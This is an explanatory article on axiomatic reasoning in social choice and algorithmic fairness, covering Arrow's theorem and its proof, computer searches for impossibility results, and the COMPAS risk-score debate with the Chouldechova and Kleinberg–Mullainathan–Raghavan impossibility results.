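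| First voter decides | a | a | b | b | anonymity |
| Second voter decides | a | b | a | b | anonymity |
| a wins unless both vote for b | a | a | a | b | neutrality |
| b wins unless both vote for a | a | b | b | b | neutrality |
| Always a tie | tie | tie | tie | tie | unanimity |
| The opposite of what both want | b | tie | tie | a | unanimity |

Whether a condition is independent depends on the other conditions on the list. Unanimity is independent here, but it would be redundant on May's list of anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, because only majority rule meets those three conditions and it already satisfies unanimity. A redundant condition does not invalidate a result, but it makes the result appear to need more assumptions than it does. Readers who reject that condition may then wrongly think they can reject the conclusion.

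Two conditions can also be equivalent in a small case but not in a larger one. Pareto efficiency forbids choosing an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. Condorcet consistency requires that an option win outright if a majority prefers it to each of the others. With two voters and two options, any rule that meets one condition also meets the other, though the reasons for wanting them are different.

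### How strong is each condition, and how surprising is the result?

One condition is clearly stronger than another when everything that meets the first also meets the second, but neither anonymity nor neutrality implies the other. To compare such conditions, Endriss and Schmidtlein propose measuring a condition's strength as the share of all possible rules that it excludes. Of the 81 rules for two voters, anonymity excludes 54, so its strength is 2/3. Neutrality and unanimity each exclude 72, so both have a strength of 8/9.

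They use strength to define how surprising a result is:

surprise = strength of all the conditions together ÷ sum of their separate strengths.

An impossibility theorem excludes every rule, so the top of the fraction is 1. The score is then high if each condition excludes little by itself, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when no rule fails more than one condition. A ban on ties excludes 65 of the 81 rules. The impossibility of combining it with anonymity and neutrality therefore scores

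1 ÷ (54/81 + 72/81 + 65/81) = 81/191, or about 0.42.

May's three conditions score about 0.41 in the same setting, so by this measure his theorem is slightly less surprising.

Weakening a condition raises the score if the impossibility survives. For example, forbidding ties only when the two voters disagree excludes 45 rules instead of 65. Anonymity and neutrality still force a tie in exactly those cases, so no rule satisfies the whole list, and the score rises to 81/171, or about 0.47. This fits the usual preference for weak axioms, because fewer people object to a weak condition and a conflict among weak conditions is harder to dismiss.

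Endriss and Schmidtlein also measure how much each condition contributes to the impossibility. They add the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and average how many further rules each one excludes. Neutrality contributes about 40 percent, the ban on ties 33 percent and anonymity 27 percent.

These numbers need careful interpretation because they give every possible rule equal weight, including the absurd ones. They also depend heavily on the number of voters. By this measure, neutrality is stronger than anonymity with two voters, equally strong with three (each allows 81 of the 6,561 possible rules), and weaker with four, even though adding a voter doesn't change anyone's reasons for wanting to treat people alike. The measure also requires a finite number of candidates, as Endriss and Schmidtlein acknowledge, so it doesn't apply directly to probabilities, which can take infinitely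 many values.

### Choosing conditions for the right reasons

A list can pass all these checks and still be rigged. Suppose a is the status quo and someone likes the rule that keeps it unless both voters choose b. They could propose two axioms, unanimity and "a split vote leaves things as they are". The rule they wanted is the only one that satisfies both. This uniqueness theorem is correct, but the second axiom just restates half of the rule.

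Thomson's *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (2001) offers a user's guide to the method that covers common mistakes in formulating axioms. Endriss and Schmidtlein report that he advises starting from the properties that matter, not from the hope of neatly characterizing a particular mechanism. Some axioms that favour the status quo are still acceptable under this advice. For example, people who design a jury system have a reason to protect defendants that they could give before anyone had proposed a voting rule. Someone who can defend an axiom only by pointing to the rule it produces has no such reason.

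Weakening a condition can be just as suspect. In decision theory, the independence axiom (unrelated to the independence of conditions on a list) requires that if someone prefers lottery P to lottery Q, they also prefer a mixture of P with a third lottery R to the same mixture of Q with R. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a version that applies only when the number of possible outcomes of R is prime. Readers would wonder why other numbers were excluded, even though a logically weaker axiom should be easier to accept. A version that excludes lotteries with probabilities below 10 percent is easier to defend, because experiments have shown that people have trouble with small probabilities.

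Endriss and Schmidtlein's measure doesn't capture this difference. If we forbid a tie only when the first voter chooses a and the second chooses b, the impossibility still holds and its surprise score rises to about 0.53. But it's hard to think of a reason to want that condition.

Gilboa and colleagues also ask what axioms are for in the study of individual decision-making. In a typical theorem, people whose choices obey certain axioms behave as if they were maximising some quantity, such as utility. One use of such theorems is to tie a word like "utility" to choices that economists can observe. Another is to persuade people to follow a rule, such as maximising utility, by deriving it from axioms they accept. Most people readily accept the axiom that if they prefer x to y and y to z, they should prefer x to z, even though maximising a number may sound like a strange way to make decisions.

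It's less obvious how axioms could help an economist who only wants to describe behaviour. If 78 percent of people make choices consistent with maximising utility, the same 78 percent make choices consistent with the equivalent axioms. Gilboa and colleagues answer that axioms are honest rhetoric, meaning arguments that would convince the person who makes them. They matter most when data can't settle which theory to use, because the theories are not yet developed, can't be tested or all fail somewhere. The psychologist Amos Tversky used to boast that he could devise an experiment to refute any axiom people showed him. Around 1950 the statistician Leonard Savage used axioms to persuade leading economists, including Paul Samuelson, to treat expected utility (the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) as the benchmark for decisions under risk. At the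 time, it was far too early to know how well the theory would predict behaviour.

Gilboa and colleagues say that axioms have a similar persuasive value in social choice. They also admit that this can be a framing effect, since the same rule may look unreasonable as a formula but compelling as a set of axioms. Someone who accepts the axioms but dislikes the formula has conflicting judgments, and could resolve the conflict by giving up either judgment.

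## Testing whether conditions on a voting rule can all be met

May's theorem covers votes between two options. With three or more, people can rank the options and let the majority decide each pair. Suppose there are three voters. Voter 1 likes A best and C least, with B in between. Voter 2's favourite is B, followed by C, and A comes last. Voter 3 puts C at the top, A in the middle and B at the bottom.

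Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A, which completes a cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another option.

Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. It lets whoever sets the agenda choose the winner. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, then C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the final winner, and starting with A against C makes B the final winner. Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings could avoid such problems, and published his answer in 1951.

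### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered a fixed set of options and a finite number of voters, each of whom ranks the options and may rank some as equal. A profile is a list of everyone's rankings. Three options allow 13 rankings, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. For each profile, a rule must say how the options compare for the group as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the five conditions in their modern form:

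1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. Nobody's ranking is too strange to count.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. "Complete" means that for any two options, at least one ranks as high as the other. "Transitive" means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. This excludes cycles.
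3. Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each voter compares x and y the same way in two profiles, the rule ranks x and y the same way in both. To rank tea against coffee, we need to know only how each voter compares tea with coffee.
5. Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the rule follows for every pair of options in every profile.

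Arrow's theorem is that if there are at least three options and finitely many voters, no rule meets all five conditions.

One way to prove it is to assume that a rule meets the first four conditions and then track which groups of voters can force a result. A group is decisive for x over y if the rule ranks x above y whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, whatever the other voters think. A group prevails for x over y if the rule ranks x above y when all its members strictly prefer x to y and all the other voters strictly prefer y to x. Prevailing is easier because the group needs to get its way only when every other voter disagrees with it.

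The first half of the proof shows that a group that prevails over one pair is decisive over every pair.

1. Suppose a group prevails for x over y, and let z be any third option. By unrestricted domain, we can choose a profile in which the members rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. We leave open how these other voters compare x with z.
2. The rule ranks x above y because the group prevails. It ranks y above z by weak Pareto, since all the voters do. By transitivity, it ranks x above z.
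3. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, only the voters' comparisons of x with z can affect how the rule ranks those two. The members prefer x, and we made no assumption about anyone else. So the group is decisive for x over z.
4. Now choose a profile in which the members rank z above x and x above y, while everyone else puts both z and y above x. The same reasoning shows that the group is decisive for z over y.
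5. Repeating these two moves reaches every pair. From A over B we get A over C, from that B over C, and from that B over A.

The second half shows that a decisive group with two or more members always contains a smaller one. Divide the group into two parts, with at least one voter in each, and consider this profile:

- First part: A, B, C
- Second part: B, C, A
- Everyone else: C, A, B

This is the majority cycle again, with groups in place of single voters. Both parts prefer B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. If it also ranks A above C, the first part prevails for A over C, because all the other voters prefer C to A. If it doesn't, C ranks at least as high as A, because the ranking is complete. B is above C, so by transitivity B is also above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part prevails for B over A. Independence of irrelevant alternatives extends each result to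 every profile with the same opinions about that pair. In either case, one of the two parts prevails over one pair, so by the first half of the proof it is decisive over every pair.

Weak Pareto makes the group of all voters decisive. We can keep dividing it into smaller decisive groups until one voter is left, and that voter is a dictator, which nondictatorship forbids. With infinitely many voters, the dividing might never end, and the theorem fails. It also fails with two options, because the first half of the proof needs a third. Majority rule meets all five conditions when there are only two options.

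The five conditions are independent. With three voters and three or more options, each of these rules fails only one of them:

| Condition failed | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority vote on each pair, accepting only profiles in which two voters submit the same strict ranking (any two) |
| Social ordering | Majority vote on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | All options always tie |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Borda count, which gives points for each place on a ballot |
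| Nondictatorship | Copy voter 1's ranking |

### Computer searches for impossibility theorems

Arrow needed an idea to find his proof. For small numbers of voters and options, a computer can often detect a conflict without one. The method is easiest to see on the familiar conflict between anonymity, neutrality and a ban on ties for two voters and two options. Let p stand for "a wins when the ballots are ab" and q for "a wins when the ballots are ba". Anonymity requires p and q to be both true or both false:

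(not p, or q) and (p, or not q)

Neutrality requires exactly one of them to be true:

(p or q) and (not p, or not q)

There are four ways to assign true or false to p and q, and each violates one of the four clauses in brackets. A program called a SAT solver ("SAT" is short for "satisfiability") can check far longer formulas. It either finds values that make every clause true or proves that there are none.

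*Axiomatic Engineering* (Endriss, 2025) describes three steps: encoding the axioms for a fixed number of voters and options, running the solver, and extending the result to other numbers by ordinary mathematics. The formulas can have millions of clauses. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin applied this approach to Arrow's theorem in 2009. They first proved two lemmas that reduce the theorem to the case of two voters and three options, as Geist and Endriss (2011) explain in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*. Even if we ignore ties, that case has 36 profiles and about 10²⁸ possible rules, but a solver can show that none satisfies the axioms.

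Geist and Endriss then searched for new theorems about a different problem, how to rank sets of objects given a ranking of the objects. A voter faces this problem when an election could end in a tie and someone else will choose among the tied candidates. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that with six or more objects, no ranking of the sets satisfies two axioms that look harmless. Under the first, adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Under the second, if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse their order.

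Their proof is short. The objects are numbered 1 to 6, from best to worst. The axioms force every set to tie with the set of just its best and worst members. If we start with the worst member alone and add the others, except the best, from worse to better, the set improves each time. The last set is therefore better than the first, and adding the best member to both makes the full set at least as good as the pair. Working down from the best member in the same way shows that the full set is no better than the pair.

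Now suppose {3} were better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}, and therefore {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. That's wrong, because the second set is the first plus a better object. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}, and therefore {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. That's also wrong, because the first set is the second plus a worse object.

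Six objects form 63 non-empty sets, and there are about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways to rank them. The solver took about five seconds to show that none of these rankings satisfies the axioms. Geist and Endriss also proved that, for a broad class of axioms, an impossibility for one number of objects also holds for every larger number. If a ranking satisfied the axioms for ten objects, ignoring four of them would leave a ranking that satisfied the axioms for six. Tang and Lin had needed new lemmas for each theorem, but this result covers every axiom in the class.

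Geist and Endriss took 20 axioms from the literature and tested all their combinations, about a million, for up to eight objects. The search took roughly a day and found 312,432 combinations that nothing can satisfy. These come down to 84 basic theorems, in each of which dropping any axiom or reducing the number of objects makes the remaining axioms satisfiable. Some of the 84 were known and others follow easily from known results, but several were new. One of the new theorems concerned four axioms that Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu had claimed in 2000 were consistent. Ricardo Arlegi found a mistake in their work in 2003, but only the search showed that the four axioms can't be satisfied together. Some of the combinations that can be satisfied with up to eight objects might still fail with nine.

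*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) describes a case where adding one option changes whether the conditions can all be met. Lederer measures the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently, and assumes that voters want the result to be as close as possible to their own ranking. Someone whose true ranking is abc would therefore prefer bac, at distance 1, to cab, at distance 2. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a closer result by submitting a false ranking. The Kemeny rule picks a ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots. With three options, it is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably, and it also treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences.

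Lederer proves that no rule meets all these conditions with four options when the number of voters is a multiple of four, or with five or more options when the number of voters is even. He used a solver to prove the cases of four options with four voters and five options with two voters, then extended them by induction. The smallest proof he found involves about 200 profiles, whereas people have condensed many similar computer proofs to fewer than 20. The readable version of one case is more than 20 pages long. Lederer and Manuel Eberl therefore checked the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, so that readers don't have to trust the solver or work through those pages.

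The number of voters limits the use of SAT solvers. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025), a study of committee elections, notes this drawback and uses linear programming instead.

Language models have made the checking much easier. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents a library of economics and computation research in which AI agents translate papers into Lean, another proof-checking language. The library contains 20 complete papers and nearly a million lines of code. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the paper's author intended. Garg reports that errors are most common in this translation, so the workflow puts each paper's definitions and theorems in a short file for people to review. Axioms in a solver's formula need the same review, because the solver can show that two clauses conflict, but a person still has to judge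 whether the clause labelled "anonymity" expresses equal treatment.

### Ways around Arrow's theorem and what they cost

Duncan Black's 1948 result drops the condition of unrestricted domain. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears are choosing a temperature for their porridge. From best to worst, Papa Bear ranks the options hot, warm, cold; Mama Bear ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby Bear ranks them warm, hot, cold. If we arrange the options from cold to hot, each bear has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences like these are called single-peaked. Black proved that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a ranking. The middle voter's favourite comes first, which here is Baby Bear's warm porridge.

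Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the ballots in the majority cycle aren't single-peaked on any line. If they were, the middle of the three options would be nobody's last choice, but in the cycle each option is last for somebody.

Black's reply works only where preferences have this shape. Other restrictions may not help. Suppose three people are dividing a cake and each cares only about their own share. The divisions 60–40–0, 0–60–40 and 40–0–60 form a cycle, because two people always gain by moving from one to the next. An even number of voters can cause problems even when preferences are single-peaked. If one voter ranks C, A, B and another B, C, A, majority voting ties A with B and B with C but puts C above A, which isn't transitive. Hervé Moulin's solution is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, but someone has to choose that ranking.

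Amartya Sen's reply uses more information about how well off each option would make people. Arrow's voters submit only rankings, partly because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Suppose we could measure it, and the voters in the majority cycle had these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Voter 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
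| Total | 16 | 19 | 15 |

Ranking by totals puts B first, then A, then C, with no cycle. But if voter 3's scale is arbitrary, we could double voter 3's numbers and they would represent the same preferences. The totals would then be 22, 19 and 25, and C would move from last to first. Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare those measurements between people. With such comparisons, we can add up everyone's utility, as utilitarians do, or rank options by how the worst-off person fares, as in John Rawls's difference principle. But we then have to defend the claim that one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

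Grades require less than this. Voters could grade each option "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the rule could rank the options by their middle grades. With an odd number of voters, at least three, this rule meets versions of all five conditions that apply to grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem doesn't cover grading. But voters need to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ widely, a closely related impossibility result applies.

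Another option is to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, or to drop it altogether, as the Borda count does. With four options, the Borda count gives four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. If one voter ranks A, B, C, D and two rank B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. This violates the condition and rewards the first voter for lying. Borda is said to have told critics that his scheme was meant for honest people.

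The condition is hard to defend, though. Arrow supported it with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. He thought the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But in this example an option disappears while people's preferences stay the same, and the condition is about changes in preferences over a fixed set of options. Gerry Mackie uses the American presidential election of 2000 to raise a different problem. Under the condition, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader can't affect how Al Gore ranks against George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

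Marc Fleurbaey recommends a weaker version, which also takes into account which other options each person considers exactly as good as x or y. He argues that the original condition excludes information needed to judge fairness. For instance, a division of fruit is free of envy if neither person would rather have the other's basket. To check this, we need to know how each person would feel about swapping, in addition to their preference between the two divisions being compared.

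If transitivity is relaxed to cover only strict preferences, not ties, some rules meet all the other conditions. But Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule gives special powers to some group of voters. The rule follows the group when its members agree, and each member can stop it from ranking x above y by strictly preferring y. If the group includes everybody, no voter is privileged, but any one voter can still stop x from ranking above y.

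### Plott and Mongin on what such theorems prove

Every reply to the theorem requires giving something up, and theorists disagree about how much the theorem should change what people believe. The economist Charles Plott surveyed the field in *Axiomatic Social Choice Theory* (1976). Endriss and Schmidtlein quote his view that when postulates about collective decisions prove inconsistent, "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly". They contrast him with the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin, who warned in 2003 against reading too much into technical results. Mongin's essay *L'axiomatisation et les théories économiques. Réponse aux critiques* compares economists' axioms with those of logic, where people state the formal system and its interpretation separately. He observes that economists rarely formalise the interpretation and often keep it fixed, and he objects to what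 normative economics calls axiomatisation.

Plott is right about anyone who believed that one rule could meet all five of Arrow's conditions, because no rule can. But the names of the conditions can mislead such a person about which one to give up. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. Under majority voting he is never on the losing side, so he counts as a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he has no influence. Unrestricted domain excludes this case because it allows profiles in which Zelig disagrees with both colleagues. A reader who knows only that the theorem is about "dictators" wouldn't see why unrestricted domain matters here.

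In 1982 the political scientist William Riker drew a much larger conclusion from Arrow's theorem, that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent idea. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, recounts how such readings became prominent in the 1980s. Some democratic theorists replied that cycles are good for democracy, and others that voting can approximate an independent standard of justice. Riker's conclusion depends on assuming that a popular will must be a ranking produced by a rule that meets all five conditions, which Arrow didn't prove. The bears have no such rule for every preference they might have had, but a majority of them still prefers warm porridge to each alternative. Mongin's warning applies to Riker's step from the theorem to democracy in general, and someone can accept both that warning and Plott's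 demand to stop asking for all five conditions at once.

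## Testing whether fairness conditions on risk scores can all be met

The usual conditions for a fair risk score conflict in some populations but not in others, unlike Arrow's conditions, which conflict for any finite group of voters ranking three or more options. Researchers worked out which populations produce the conflict after a public argument about COMPAS, a program that courts in many parts of the United States use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to commit another crime, using a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race.

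In May 2016, ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* reported that the scores were wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the numbers, which cover 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reporters counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

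| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, didn't reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, didn't reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Both sides of the argument took their figures from counts like these, using four rates:

- The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends: 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants.
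- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk. It was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants (45 percent) and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants (23 percent).
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, which was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated higher risk who do reoffend. It was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

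ProPublica complained about the two error rates. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that PPV was about equal, meaning that people rated higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Other critics of the story pointed to calibration, which compares reoffending rates at every score. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 70 percent of the people who score 70 percent go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. COMPAS scores aren't percentages, so the comparable test is whether people with the same score, such as 7, reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS approximately passes this test.

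ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing the tool from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal would see it differently. Both viewpoints count the same 805 Black defendants who were rated higher risk but did not reoffend. A judge considers them as a share of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk, while a defendant who does not reoffend considers them as a share of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not.

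The data had a flaw, but correcting it doesn't settle the argument. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the dataset contained too many reoffenders, and that fixing this lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The correction changes the PPVs but hardly affects the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders.

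### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that simple arithmetic links the two sides' measures. In a group of N people with base rate p, the tool "flags" those it rates higher risk.

1. Of the pN people who reoffend, the tool misses a share FNR. It correctly flags the other pN × (1 − FNR).
2. These people make up a share PPV of everyone flagged. So for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people whom the tool flags wrongly.
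3. The false positive rate is the number of people flagged wrongly divided by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend. N cancels out, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, and the false positive rates can't match unless both are zero. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each:

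| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders missed | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

Any two of the three measures can match if the third can differ. We could keep the PPVs equal and lower group A's false positive rate to 17 percent, but the tool would then miss about 74 percent of group A's reoffenders. If we instead gave group B the same error rates as group A, the tool would flag 460 people in group B, and only 39 percent of them would reoffend.

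Moving the cutoff doesn't remove the gap in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for groups with these same base rates and finds a gap across the whole range of cutoffs. Chouldechova found that COMPAS also had a substantial gap at a higher cutoff than the one ProPublica used, which some critics had thought too low.

We can also use the identity to see how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If the tool had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would be about 27 percent, so the difference in base rates alone would produce most of the gap between 45 and 23 percent. But the base rates are rates of arrest. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same behaviour, that difference affects the base rates and every figure that depends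 on them.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

A tool that only sorts people into "higher risk" and "low risk" throws away information, so a finer score might seem to offer a way out. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They asked for three things:

- Calibration within groups.
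- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. The theorem applies whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores.

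The proof is short. Suppose 100 people in a group have a calibrated score of 70 percent. Then 70 of them reoffend, and their scores add up to 70. The same goes for every other score, so the group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so for each group

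(1 − p)x + py = p.

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 0.4x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every non-reoffender therefore scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and there is no conflict. Even then, the most obvious score that meets all three conditions assigns everybody the base rate, which is no use to a judge.

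The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, a weaker condition than calibration. It requires the difference between the groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proved that this still conflicts with equal error rates. They conflict because, in the algebra above, a group's average score is x + p(y − x), so a base rate 0.2 higher raises the average by 0.2 × (y − x). For that to equal 0.2, y − x must be 1, which happens only with perfect prediction.

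Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, defend a still weaker condition that does avoid the conflict. Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in use. That seems too weak to replace calibration. A program that assigns scores of 0 and 1 by coin toss satisfies spanning and treats both groups the same, but its scores carry no information about anyone.

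### How nearly a score can meet the conditions

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, which matters because error rates don't need to match exactly in practice. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, either the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect. As the allowed error shrinks to zero, so does the allowed distance from one of those two cases.

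If the base rates in the example stay at 0.5 and 0.3 and calibration stays exact, but each balance condition can fail by up to five percentage points, group B's non-reoffenders must still have an average score of at most 7.5 percent and its reoffenders an average of at least 82.5 percent. COMPAS is far less accurate than that, since it classified only about 65 percent of the Broward County defendants correctly.

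Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are much more optimistic. They require only that FPR, FNR and PPV be similar across groups, and they find many combinations that qualify when the tolerance is five points and the base rates differ by less than 20 points. Even a 20-point difference leaves room for some. Suppose a tool flags 250 people in group A, of whom 200 reoffend, and 176 in group B, of whom 132 reoffend:

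| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 80% | 75% |
| FNR | 60% | 56% |
| FPR | 10% | about 6% |

No gap exceeds five points. This doesn't contradict the approximate theorem, because PPV concerns only the people the tool flags. Among those it doesn't flag, 40 percent reoffend in group A and about 20 percent in group B, so a low-risk rating means something different in each group.

The example also works partly because the tool flags few people, which keeps both false positive rates low and close together. Non-reoffenders in group A are still 1.6 times as likely as those in group B to be wrongly flagged. ProPublica's headline finding was also a ratio of this kind ("nearly twice"). If PPV and FNR match exactly, the base rates alone fix the ratio of the false positive rates. For these groups it is 7 to 3, however good the tool is, as long as it produces some false positives. *No-Free-Fairness*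 (2026) measures disparities as ratios and proves further impossibility results about them. Anyone who says the conditions can nearly be met therefore has to specify whether "nearly" means a difference of a few percentage points or a ratio close to 1.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that stayed within their limits. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the rural and urban base rates differ by 12 points, they found suitable selections of 5 to 90 percent of the students. For the German exam, where the difference is 18 points, they found none. In data on diabetes risk, where the base rates for men and women differ by 45 points, only selections of 5 to 10 percent worked. Because the search used the actual outcomes, it shows only that suitable selections exist. A tool that has to predict outcomes from people's characteristics may be unable to find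 them.

People can also try to create the equal-base-rates exception by resampling their data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues with hiring data. Resampling seemed to produce parity on the traditional measures, but Sariola and colleagues still found a disparity of about 10 percent when they measured it with data from an audit study.

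### Hedden's people, coins and rooms

Even if no risk score can meet all the conditions, a fair one may not need to. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He collects eleven statistical criteria and argues that at most one of them, calibration within groups, is necessary for a prediction to be fair, in the sense of not being unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to.

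In one thought experiment, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. The obvious way to predict whose coins will land heads is to use each person's label as their score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and this one ignores which room each person is in.

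Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. Ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
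| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Two further criteria, both ratios of the quantities above, also fail. The predictions are better in room A because its coins are more lopsided. Hedden concludes that ten of the criteria are not necessary for fairness, because the method violates them and is still perfectly fair.

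The impossibility theorems do not apply here because the base rates are equal. We could meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions by giving everybody a score of 0.5, but we would have to ignore the labels, which is a good reason to doubt the balance conditions even when a score can satisfy them.

Hedden gives less argument in favor of calibration itself. It is the one criterion he has not ruled out, and he adds that without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. He also shows that calibration can conflict with the view, held by many people, that a fair score must ignore group membership. In his example, the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. A calibrated score then has to depend on the room. Hedden would keep calibration and allow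 the score to use the room.

He accepts that violating the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. Unfairness can also come from how people use a prediction, or from the society that produced the data. He claims only that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair.

### Replies to Hedden

Hertweck (2023) replies to Hedden in *People are not coins*, a summary of a paper she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Predicting how a labelled coin will land requires no information about anyone else's coin, whereas most machine learning predicts what one person will do from data about other people. A defendant can therefore object to a prediction because it rests on what strangers did, but the people in Hedden's rooms have no such objection.

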